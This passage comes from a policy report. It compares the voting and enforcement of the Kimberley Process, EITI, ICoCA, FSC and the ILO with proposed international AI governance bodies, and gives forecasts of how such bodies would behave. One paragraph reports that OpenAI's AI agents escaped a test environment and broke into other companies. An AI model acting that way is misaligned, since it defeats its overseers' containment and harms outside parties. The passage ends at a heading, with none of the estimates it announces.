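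In November 2025, at a plenary in Dubai, governments considered a text that would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies. The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out violence by states, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). African producers said that wording about "state actors" could infringe their sovereignty.

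Russia's war in Ukraine made a deal much less likely. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement following the 22nd Kimberley Process Plenary on conflict diamonds* (2025) says that Russia blocked discussion of its own diamonds for the fourth year in a row. A researcher in the Civil Society Coalition told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that still certified Russian stones as conflict-free. The G7 countries and the EU had already banned Russian diamonds from their own markets, so they could act without the scheme.

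Delegates at the Dubai meeting could not agree on a closing statement or on a chair for 2026 either. India eventually became chair, and the next plenary, in New Delhi, ended on 4 December 2026 with the definition still unresolved. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the president of the World Diamond Council had asked delegates for "a decision on two words". The plenary adopted four administrative decisions, on matters such as its secretariat's budget.

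### The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative

Companies and civil society organisations vote alongside countries in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). Under the rules of association in EITI (2023), each of the three groups holds a third of the votes at the members' meeting. A resolution needs two-thirds of all votes cast and at least a third of the votes from each group. Any group can therefore block a resolution if more than two-thirds of its votes go against it, even if the other two groups support it. The Employers' group at the ILO cannot do this, even when it votes unanimously.

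The Board has a chair, nine members from countries, six from companies and five from civil society. When it votes, a decision needs 13 votes in favour, again including a third of each group. Four of the five civil society members, or five of the six company members, can therefore block a decision. Each group chooses its own representatives, whereas at the ILO governments formally nominate the employer and worker delegates.

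#### Validation and suspension

A country that voluntarily joins EITI sets up a national group of officials, companies and civil society, and publishes regular reports on its extractive industries. Every two to four years, in a process called validation, assessors score the country's transparency, the involvement of all three parties and the results out of 100. A "poor" score can lead to temporary suspension, and a "very poor" score or repeated failure to improve can lead to delisting, according to ThisDay's *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026).

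The Board refused Nigeria that extension in June 2026, although an industry report that Nigeria considered critical to its case would not be ready until October. Assessors visited in August as planned. According to a statement from Nigeria's own EITI agency in Arise News' *EITI assessors commend Nigeria’s progress in extractive sector transparency* (2026), they praised the country's disclosures.

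EITI has also carried out its threats. It delisted Afghanistan after a two-year suspension for breaches of its rules protecting civil society (EITI 2024). It suspended Ethiopia in July 2022 for missing a reporting deadline. The national group had stopped meeting by then, and EITI took the country off the validation schedule because conditions did not allow an assessment (EITI 2025). In both countries, armed conflict or political collapse had already ended most of the work, so suspension could change little.

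The Philippines was a harder test because its government was still taking part. In Publish What You Pay's *Statement by the Civil Society Constituency of the EITI Board*, the civil society members objected that the Board had recognised serious restrictions on civil society there but had not suspended the country. They had enough votes to block a decision, but they needed other members' votes to impose a sanction.

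Governments also help to judge one another. NCN Guyana (2026) reports that Guyana's natural resources minister joined the EITI Board in June 2026, about six weeks after Guyana's own validation began. EITI's rules bar members from voting on matters in which they have a direct personal interest, which should keep the minister from voting on Guyana's validation. But countries still have an incentive to treat one another gently, as they do on the ILO's Governing Body.

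#### Effects on corruption and revenue

There is little good evidence on whether any of this reduces corruption. 3ie's *The effect of transparency and accountability interventions in the extractive sector* (2020) searched for rigorous studies of openness in oil, gas and mining and found only 20 that met its criteria. Half of the impact evaluations concerned EITI.

As with ILO ratification, the main difficulty is that governments that join may already be reforming. Fenton Villar dealt with this by giving more weight to non-members that resembled members at the start, then comparing how both groups changed. Corruption scores improved significantly more among the members, contrary to many earlier studies. That is encouraging, but the scores rest largely on what people believe about a country, and joining a well-known anti-corruption scheme could improve a country's reputation before anything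 else changes.

Pafadnam (2024), in *How does implementing the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) affect economic growth*, found that countries that implemented the EITI received more foreign investment and more revenue from their resources. The effect on long-term growth was mixed. Pafadnam suggests this may be partly because the EITI had no effect on corruption, though research findings on that point still conflict.

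Estimates from Germany's development ministry (BMZ, 2026) also link membership to investment in some countries, including Guyana, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Guyana is a poor example because it began pumping oil from enormous offshore fields two years after joining in 2017, and oil companies would have invested there anyway.

### Security companies and forests

By 2013 more than 700 private security companies had signed a code of conduct on matters such as the use of force and the treatment of detainees. When the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) opened in Geneva that year to monitor the code, 135 companies, about one in five, joined as founding members. Some of the others may have closed or merged, but the drop suggests that many firms preferred a code without monitoring.

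ICoCA's board has four seats each for governments, companies and civil society. A person harmed by a guard normally has to use the company's own complaints procedure. ICoCA can judge whether that procedure is fair and can suspend or expel the company, but it cannot order compensation. Membership matters most where a customer or a law requires it. Some US State Department security contracts require membership, and Swiss law requires companies that provide security abroad from Switzerland to adhere to the code.

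The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) was founded in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a forest treaty. It has economic, social and environmental chambers, but none for governments. Each chamber holds a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries, and a motion needs support in all three. Companies that want the FSC label choose and pay the auditors who inspect them, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

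In 2015 the environmental group WWF Germany accused the Austrian timber company Schweighofer of buying illegally cut wood in Romania while it held FSC certificates. Routine audits had not examined everything the company bought, and an outside organisation with its own investigators had to raise the problem. An FSC panel upheld the main allegations. The FSC first put Schweighofer on probation, then cut all ties in February 2017 after environmental groups protested.

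### How they compare with the ILO

An invited group can disrupt little by leaving, as the Kimberley departures show. The scheme lost some credibility when Global Witness and IMPACT left, but it kept making decisions. The Employers' group, by contrast, has permanent seats at the ILO, and it stopped a committee there in 2012 without leaving the organisation.

It is also harder to test whether civil society groups are representative, because many lack the kind of membership figures the Permanent Court used to compare the Dutch unions. EITI avoids the problem by letting its civil society members write their own selection rules. This protects them from governments but leaves outsiders with few grounds for objecting to who is selected.

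Voting would have ended the deadlock over conflict diamonds, but the result would have depended on how many votes the EU had. The Dubai chair said that 30 countries supported the new definition, and JCK names six participants that opposed it. Under the ILO's two-thirds rule, 30 votes to 6 would have been enough. If the EU's 27 members had voted separately, the count would have been 30 to 32. Civil society also opposed a definition that left out states, so the 30-to-6 result would have overridden its main demand. Majority voting among governments ends deadlock but does not give anyone else more say.

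Consensus probably has a drawback beyond such disputes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, summarises a survey in which people who work at international organisations associated consensus rules with worse problem-solving, and access for non-state groups with greater legitimacy. The survey measured opinions rather than results, but those opinions fit Kimberley's record fairly well.

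An ILO Convention binds a state more firmly than membership of any of these bodies. A state that has ratified can usually withdraw only during one year in every ten, whereas the United States left EITI's reporting system in 2017 with immediate effect. The voluntary bodies can expel members that break the rules, which the ILO avoids doing. But expulsion also ends most of their supervision, and it only works on members that would lose something by being expelled.

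The Kimberley Process is not based on a treaty and gives civil society no vote, yet it has the best evidence of an effect in practice. The most likely reason is that diamonds without a certificate lost access to most of the world market, much as the Maritime Labour Convention made bad conditions on board expensive for shipowners. EITI shares power far more evenly, but a country that leaves can still sell its oil.

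## Who would sit and vote in the proposed AI bodies

People who propose international AI bodies usually describe what the body should do in much more detail than who would vote in it. Two recent designs would give companies and civil society equal standing with states, though one does so only on an advisory council. Older designs and the bodies that governments have set up leave most of the power with governments. The most prominent proposals of 2026 came from frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models and which any such body would have to regulate.

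### Designs with a formal role for companies and civil society

Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, borrows most directly from the ILO. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Huang proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization whose council would give affected communities, technology developers and member states an equal voice. This proposal is separate from the organisation of the same name that China and 28 other countries founded eight days before the article appeared.

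Huang describes the ILO as giving governments, employers and workers one vote each, but governments have two. An equal split among states, developers and communities would therefore leave states weaker than they are in the ILO's plenary, because the other two groups together could outvote them two to one.

The council would only advise, so states would lose little by being outvoted in it. An intergovernmental organisation founded by treaty would make binding decisions, and every state would be equal in its main assembly. Huang prefers this partly because it would give poorer countries some leverage over technologically advanced ones. States would first agree a general convention, then add obligations through protocols as they agreed on more. Huang's proposal copies the ILO's three-way split but not the vote the ILO gives employers and workers on the text of treaties.

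The organisation would check whether states complied, drawing on the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Separate bodies, each with its own voting rules, would pool computing resources and evaluate frontier models. Advanced member states would pay into a fund for transferring technology to poorer ones. Huang does not specify the majority needed for a binding standard, the penalty for breaking one, or who would choose the representatives of "affected communities". The last gap matters most for the council because AI affects almost everyone, so whoever picked the representatives would largely decide what the group wanted.

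*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, a 2025 article by Bayer from Budapest Business University, proposes giving non-states much more representation, with states, companies, researchers and civil society represented equally. The organisation's only task would be to prevent catastrophes from the most advanced AI. It would not cover privacy, bias or market regulation, on which Bayer sees no prospect of global agreement. The European Union would launch it, and two emergency units could meet within hours if a dangerous system appeared.

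Bayer gives no vote counts. If the four groups had equal votes, states would hold a quarter of them, compared with half at the ILO. To compensate, states could veto foundational standards but not technical enforcement. Bayer does not say whether a single state could use this veto or only the states as a group. A veto for every state would make the organisation work much like the Kimberley Process, and a group veto would make it more like EITI.

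To enforce its rules, the organisation would control application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which outside software sends requests to a model running on a company's servers. It would keep a registry of APIs for high-risk models. A company that broke the rules could lose its place in the registry, have its access keys revoked or appear on a public list of offenders. Registered APIs would also share an internet domain, .aiapi, so customers could recognise them. Bayer argues that this scheme needs no treaty ratification because it is a market-access condition that applies directly to companies.

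Bayer admits that companies could get around the registry with unregistered or cloned APIs, or with closed systems that outsiders never use. Closed systems are probably the biggest problem, because a developer that keeps its best model in-house, for instance to help build the next one, offers no public API to switch off. People can also run a downloaded model without an API. Developers also hold the access keys, and they would have seats in the organisation that decided whether to revoke those keys.

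To reduce the risk of capture, Bayer proposes rotating seats, letting anyone nominate members of working groups, and publishing the organisation's decisions and audit results. Companies would help regulate APIs but could not define the categories of risk on their own. Bayer does not say who would pay for this or who would count as an independent researcher. Many leading AI researchers work for frontier developers, so a loose definition could give the industry influence over two of the four groups.

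### Designs that rely on states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether countries, rather than companies or individual models, regulate their AI industries to an agreed minimum standard. Certified countries could then stop selling specialised chips to uncertified countries and refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from them.

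The idea comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but does not ground planes. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related rules.

In the strongest version, a country would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Countries normally prefer that others bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under this rule, a country that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk its own access to the market. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version is harder to launch. If one of the largest markets left, others might drop the requirement too.

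National regulators would inspect the companies, because states with frontier developers would not want international inspectors to learn technical secrets. The organisation would monitor companies itself only where a state asked it to, which would help countries too small to build a regulator. As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues suggest that states license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They expect regulators to adjust the threshold for models as algorithms improve.

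The board of the organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would include members from the technical and civil society communities alongside states with and without frontier AI industries. They also consider making the organisation a public-private partnership like Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which has companies and charities on its board. They cite the three equal chambers of the Forest Stewardship Council as a way to limit industry capture. They do not choose a voting rule, but their options for giving powerful states more influence include votes weighted by GDP, permanent seats and decisions by consensus.

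Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four possible bodies:

- an intergovernmental commission of experts to build agreement about risks and opportunities, modelled on the UN's climate panel
- a governance organisation to set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance
- a public-private partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI
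- a joint research project on AI safety

They left open whether the governance organisation should be intergovernmental or multistakeholder, and did not assign votes. They were unsure which procedures would make it both legitimate and effective. States could limit initial membership to a few countries with frontier developers, which would speed up decisions but make it harder to persuade others to join later.

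The table compares the governance organisation with the other three designs.

| Design | Members | Votes | Binding force | Inspection | Sanctions | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | States, with developers and affected communities on an advisory council | States equal in the assembly; equal voice on the council | Treaty standards | The organisation monitors compliance | Not specified | Advanced states pay into a technology fund; otherwise not specified |
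| Bayer | States, companies, researchers, civil society | Equal representation and a state veto on foundational standards; no counts | Conditions for staying in the API registry | Audits and automated checks of APIs | Removal from the registry, loss of access keys, public listing | Not specified |
| Trager and colleagues | States, with technical and civil society members on the board | Several options, none chosen | National laws | The organisation audits states; national regulators inspect companies | Import and export restrictions | Not specified |
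| Ho and colleagues | States alone, or states and others | Not specified | Standards, perhaps with a later compliance regime | Optional, from self-reporting to visits to data centres | Possible import bans or loss of access to AI and computing | Not specified |

Since 2023 governments have used trade controls on AI without an international body to certify who should face them. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get China to agree to slow AI development. He expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Trager and colleagues wanted trade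 restrictions to follow from a common standard, whereas Salib would have the United States use them as leverage over China.

### The bodies that exist

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one of two bodies that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. It has 40 experts and resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described. The panel summarises the evidence without prescribing policy. Its experts serve as individuals, so a company scientist can take part but does not represent the company. The Assembly's resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or employer and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest.

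The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting for governments and other interested groups. Companies and civil society can speak there but have no vote, and a vote would give them little power because the meeting adopts no binding rules.

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). It is outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Of the founders named in these reports, which include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, only China is home to a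 frontier developer.

Xinhua's account of the agreement covers its aims but not its voting rules, budget or powers, and mentions no seats for companies or civil society. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), said the next day that AI cannot be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He proposed a seat for every nation, which would broaden the membership but still leave non-state groups to speak through their governments.

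Several governments also run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and cooperate through an international network. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies and civil society groups have no seats in the network, but companies still have a good deal of influence over its work because the institutes need their cooperation to examine a model before its release.

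### What the AI companies propose

OpenAI put forward several ideas in 2026 that differ in how much power they would give governments. In May it supported a US-led global body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* described a network of national institutions that would agree on common methods.

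Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then called in July for an international forum of government representatives, independent experts "and others" to serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs". Countries and companies that joined and followed the rules would get access to the technology. This would be another market-access condition, but frontier developers own the technology, so the forum could withhold it only if the developers agreed or their governments required them to restrict access.

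SiliconANGLE notes that enforcement is an open question because outsiders can barely see into the data centres where developers train their models. It also reports that analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

The plan OpenAI published in September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, would not be enforceable in that sense. It is mainly about recursive self-improvement, the company's term for AI systems that do more and more of the work of developing their successors. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAISI and national industry bodies would develop technical standards with the other institutes in the network. The standards would cover how to measure automated AI research, when people must review it, and how companies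 should report incidents.

These standards would not require a licence or government approval for any model. Each government would decide whether to put them into law, so, like an ILO Recommendation, they would not bind states. OpenAI wants developers, independent experts and academics to be consulted in the process. Constantin's account does not mention consulting unions, consumer groups or other civil society organisations, or giving anyone a vote.

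Companies would have the largest role in the proposal that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the AI companies would agree on the limits among themselves and would need safeguards in place before each step up. In another policy statement, OpenAI promises a voluntary effort with other developers to write standards "with or without government support". Under that arrangement, companies would be the only members and would not need to ask for seats beside governments.

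#### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legislation instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists five principles for an American law on frontier AI: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

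None of the five principles involves an international body. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Companies would help governments set the pace, but Amodei does not propose giving them a vote.

The proposals met with "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Critics usually use this term to mean that established companies are seeking rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

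The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already does some of what the law would require. Evaluators work inside the company, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the speed limit. It could therefore adapt more cheaply than a competitor starting from nothing. But a 60- to 90-day wait would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's current one, and the rule would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

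Asking for a law is different from controlling the people who enforce it, and Congress could change every part of Amodei's outline. A regulator that relied on Anthropic for staff or test methods would be stronger evidence of capture, as would a law that put heavy costs on small developers whose models posed little danger. An industry-only agreement like the one OpenAI suggests carries a more direct risk of capture, because the companies would write the limits and decide whether they had met them.

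### The democratic case against company seats

Political scientists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal of Stockholm University doubt that technology companies can make AI governance more democratic. Their paper, *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, starts from the idea that people affected by decisions should have an equal say in them, directly or through representatives. They call those who make decisions on behalf of others "democratic agents."

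Democratic agents need authorisation. Voters can give it directly, as they do when they elect the European Parliament, or an authorised body can delegate it. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. Nobody has authorised AI companies to decide for the public, so they represent only themselves. Erman and Furendal argue that this would hold even if a company accurately passed on citizens' concerns, because its authority would not come from the people affected.

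Erman and Furendal distinguish three sources of influence. AI companies have epistemic authority, because governments trust them to know the technology, and market authority, because economies depend on their products. Campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch have moral authority, which comes from working for goals that most people consider good. States have usually delegated public tasks to groups with moral authority. Erman and Furendal therefore think that civil society groups, and perhaps scientific ones, have better prospects than companies of becoming democratic agents.

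Companies could still be "agents of democracy". For example, a company that published its safety tests would make governance more transparent without gaining any right to decide for others. This would count for little if the company did it only to win customers' trust.

A treaty giving companies seats would arguably be a form of delegation, since the elected governments that signed it would provide the authorisation that Erman and Furendal find missing. This would only partly meet their criticism, because the companies' managers would still answer to their owners. The ILO's employer delegates also speak for private interests and are not expected to represent the public. Erman and Furendal have a good argument against presenting company seats as a democratic reform, but it does not rule out seats that serve another purpose. They accept that involving non-state actors could improve decisions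 without making them more democratic.

### Expertise, access and compliance

The most obvious reason to involve companies is their expertise. Trager and colleagues expect standards to go out of date quickly unless the people who write them stay in close contact with industry. Company staff have also helped design the proposed institutions. Two of Trager's co-authors worked at Microsoft, and Ho's included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their involvement shows how much of the relevant knowledge is inside the industry, but it doesn't discredit the designs, which would put real limits on those companies.

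The debate over OpenAI's November proposal shows both the value and the risk of relying on this knowledge. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring how advanced a model is by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and argued that the measure would miss important abilities and be easy to game. Few outsiders could have tested the idea so quickly. Rival companies can correct one another, at least where their interests differ, but they could also do this as advisers if someone else made the decision.

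Bayer also wants companies inside the organisation because they own the infrastructure and the channels through which people use advanced models. Without their cooperation, an inspector may see only what a company chooses to release. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The arrangement gives outsiders an unusually close view of a frontier developer, and it did not require Anthropic to have a seat in an international body. The access is voluntary, but a law could make it compulsory, whereas giving companies a vote in such a body would not.

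One argument for including companies is that they obey rules more readily if they helped to write them. This is plausible, and designers of international bodies make a similar argument about powerful states. Trager and colleagues point out that some participants may not join unless they get extra influence, even if this makes the body somewhat less fair. But a state can refuse to join a treaty, whereas a company has to obey the law of the country where it operates, so the United States and China can regulate developers without their consent. Companies' bargaining power lies in their influence over whether those two governments join.

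AI companies already use their influence without formal seats. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met world leaders at the G7 summit in France in 2026, and Sam Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council in September. A formal seat could make some of this lobbying visible, especially if the body recorded votes by name, as the ILO does. But companies would still hold private meetings, so a seat would add to their influence unless lobbying rules also changed.

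It is also unclear who would speak for the industry. Parekh notes that Amodei and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. A single industry group would have to choose between such positions or leave them out. Giving each company one vote would let the many firms that use AI outvote the few that build frontier models, while weighting votes by computing power or revenue would give those few control of the group.

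Companies could therefore contribute most of what they have to offer without a vote, as long as they had a right to be heard. They could receive drafts, propose changes and have their objections published, while others made the decisions. The case for giving companies a vote is stronger in a voluntary scheme such as the one OpenAI describes, where the rules would apply only to companies that had agreed to them.

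## What the ILO record predicts for AI bodies

No AI body with binding powers and votes for companies exists, so using the ILO to predict how one would behave is reasoning by analogy. Researchers have argued at length about when such analogies work for AI, mostly over comparisons with nuclear weapons.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work say the two technologies are too different. Private companies build AI, which is software with thousands of uses, while governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start.

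Hatz replies that many uses of an analogy don't need close similarity. Researchers can use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and learn from failures. One failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Although AI models are very different from bombs, a country that is behind in AI could reject a treaty for the same reason.

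Predicting from the ILO record requires more similarity between the two cases than drawing a warning from it, but less than copying a policy outright. The cause of the earlier outcome must be present in the new case, but the rest can differ. The Employers' group challenged the Committee of Experts because it had permanent seats, disliked the burden that the Committee's reading of Convention No. 87 placed on employers, and had no quick way to get a ruling. Those conditions could easily arise in an AI body. But the low ratification of the ILO's social security Conventions probably reflects the work of coordinating insurance systems, so it is no guide to AI.

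Even when the ILO is a good match for an AI body, predicting from its record raises problems that Hatz also finds in the nuclear literature. We cannot observe how the institution would have done under different rules, and lessons often come from a single case. A pattern that also appears in trade or climate treaties is therefore a safer basis for prediction than one found only at the ILO.

### Five predictions

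These predictions are for a body that can adopt binding AI rules and gives votes to states, developers and civil society. The percentages are rough judgements based on the ILO's record, before adjusting for how AI differs from labour.

#### Adoption takes years

At least two years will pass between the decision to start work on a binding rule and its adoption (85%).

The platform work Convention took 39 months. By then, unions had campaigned for it for more than eight years, according to *Historic victory for platform workers*, a statement from the International Transport Workers' Federation.

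International agreements in other fields have been no faster. Cihon, Maas and Kemp point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and then waited another eight for it to enter into force. Trade talks slowed as more countries joined. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

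The main reason to doubt this prediction is that frightened governments can move much faster. A commission designed the ILO in under eight weeks, when governments feared revolution, and an AI disaster might make them act as quickly. But fear doesn't guarantee a deal. After 1945 the great powers seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic weapons but failed to agree.

#### A leading state stays out

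If an international AI body adopts a rule that could force a developer to delay or stop training a frontier model, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the United States and China will still not have accepted it five years later.

The United States has not ratified about 93% of ILO Conventions, and China has not ratified the two main ones on union rights. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, is a similar case. Forethought tentatively concludes that the Authority lost the United States as a member because developing countries would not accept weighted voting.

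The United States and China both ratified the ILO's Convention on the worst forms of child labour, and they might both accept an AI treaty that imposed few obligations on them. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. In 2015, for instance, negotiators removed most of the legal obligations from the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without Senate approval. If the United States and China both sign an AI treaty quickly, it will probably require little of either country.

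#### Publicity alone changes little

If supervisors announce that a leading state is letting a developer break a rule on frontier training, and no penalty follows, there is an 80% chance that the practice will still be going on a year later.

More than 20 years of ILO criticism have not restored free unions in Belarus. Poland, Myanmar and Qatar made concessions when, besides facing ILO criticism, they risked losing credit, trade or the chance to host the World Cup.

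Companies may be more sensitive to criticism than dictators. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Sam Altman, the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A developer can evidently react quickly to an embarrassing failure, but it may be less willing to stop a practice that puts it ahead of its competitors, especially if its government approves.

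#### Developers challenge the supervisors

Once the supervisors first interpret a rule in a way that costs developers a lot, there is a 60% chance that the developers' group will formally deny the supervisors' authority to interpret rules within the next ten years.

Employers at the ILO argued that national governments should decide the scope of the right to strike, according to the employment law firm Littler. If an AI treaty left "adequate safeguards" undefined, developers could make the same argument about that term.

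Confidence is lower here because the ILO supplies only one dispute on this scale, and it took 30 years to develop.

#### A large payer uses its money

A government or company that supplies more than a fifth of an AI body's budget will probably (75%), within ten years, withhold money or threaten to in order to change the body's staff, agenda or rules.

The United States did this in the 1970s, when its dues made up a quarter of the ILO's budget. Its arrears since 2024, whatever the reason for them, have again forced the ILO to cut staff.

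Leverage is weaker than control, though. The United States rejoined the ILO in 1980 without getting the Soviet bloc's delegates removed. Votes set when a body is founded may give a country more influence than later payments do. Forethought quotes an assessment that the United States has more influence at the World Bank than its current costs would justify, because votes there depend on ownership shares that once roughly matched what each country paid.

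### If each group held a third of the votes

Several proposals for AI bodies would give each group equal weight. Suppose such a body gives 100 votes each to states, developers and civil society, and adopts rules by two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, a rule needs 200 votes to pass. If all the developers vote against it, one more "no" from either of the other groups is enough to block it.

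The ILO's two-to-one-to-one split gives a very different result on the same scale:

| | Equal thirds | ILO split |
|---|---|---|
| States | 100 | 150 |
| Developers (employers at the ILO) | 100 | 75 |
| Civil society (workers at the ILO) | 100 | 75 |
| Votes needed to adopt a rule | 200 | 200 |
| Extra votes a united business group needs to block it | 1 | 26 |
| Can the two non-state groups adopt a rule that every state opposes? | Yes | No |

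Under equal thirds, developers can block a rule without an ally if one delegate from another group is ill or abstains. The rule then needs 200 of the remaining 299 votes, but only 199 delegates are left to support it.

The last row of the table would worry governments more, because developers and civil society could together pass a rule that every state opposed. If the rule bound only the states that ratified it, states could ignore it. If it bound them automatically, most would probably refuse to join the body, as many would have refused to join the ILO on those terms in 1919.

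This assumes that developers vote together, which they may not. If five companies held 20 votes each and one voted differently, the other four would need 21 votes from elsewhere to block a measure. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a 2026 industry letter in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. ILO employers have not always voted together either. As at the ILO, the threat of blocking a measure would probably matter most during negotiations.

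Lowering the threshold to 60% would make rules harder to block. A rule would need 180 votes, so a united developers' group would need 21 allies to block it. Giving states half the votes would make blocking slightly harder than the lower threshold would, and would also stop the other two groups from outvoting the states.

### How AI differs from labour

Labour law covers millions of employers across every country, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Having so few parties should make agreement quicker, as it did for tariffs in 1947. But Cihon and colleagues cite research suggesting that central rules for a new technology come slowly when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when industry knows far more than governments. Both are true of AI, so the effects on speed may roughly cancel out. The effect on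 funding is clearer. An AI body would have few rich contributors to choose from, so each would have more leverage than the ILO's contributors do.

Civil society groups also lack much of what makes unions useful to the ILO. A union can strike, which costs an employer money regardless of how the Conference votes. Unions also supply most of the outside information that the Committee of Experts receives. An advocacy group can publish a report or walk out, as Global Witness did when it left the Kimberley Process. Without something like unions, an AI body's supervisors would receive less information and have less pressure behind their criticism, and developers would meet less resistance when they challenged that criticism.

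AI also changes much faster than factory work. The ILO took more than three years over the platform work Convention, long enough for thirteen of the 90-day waits that Amodei proposes between models. Negotiators could write the rules in general terms so that they lasted longer, but somebody would then have to decide what the terms meant for each new model, which would make disputes over interpretation more likely. Cihon and colleagues also warn that slow rule-making lets some actors establish their own practice as the working standard.

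A country that ignores the eight-hour day mainly harms its own workers and takes some trade from its competitors. A dangerous model from a single developer outside an AI agreement could do harm everywhere. Convention No. 190 can do some good when 31% of states have ratified it, but a limit on frontier training might be nearly useless if either of the two leading countries stayed out.

This gives both of them a reason to join that no labour treaty offered, but also a reason not to be the first to slow down. According to a study Hatz cites, the superpowers reached the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they realised that each could destroy the other, and a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of the benefits of restraint.

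Verification could be easier or harder than in labour law, depending on the rule. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that if inspectors focused on chips, verification could be no harder than problems nuclear arms control has managed before. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Once a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) leak, others can copy them freely.

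Inspectors would therefore find it easier to check how much computing power a developer has than how safe its model is. A limit on chips would also require less interpretation from supervisors than a general duty of safety, and give developers less to dispute.

Taken together, the differences change the estimates as follows:

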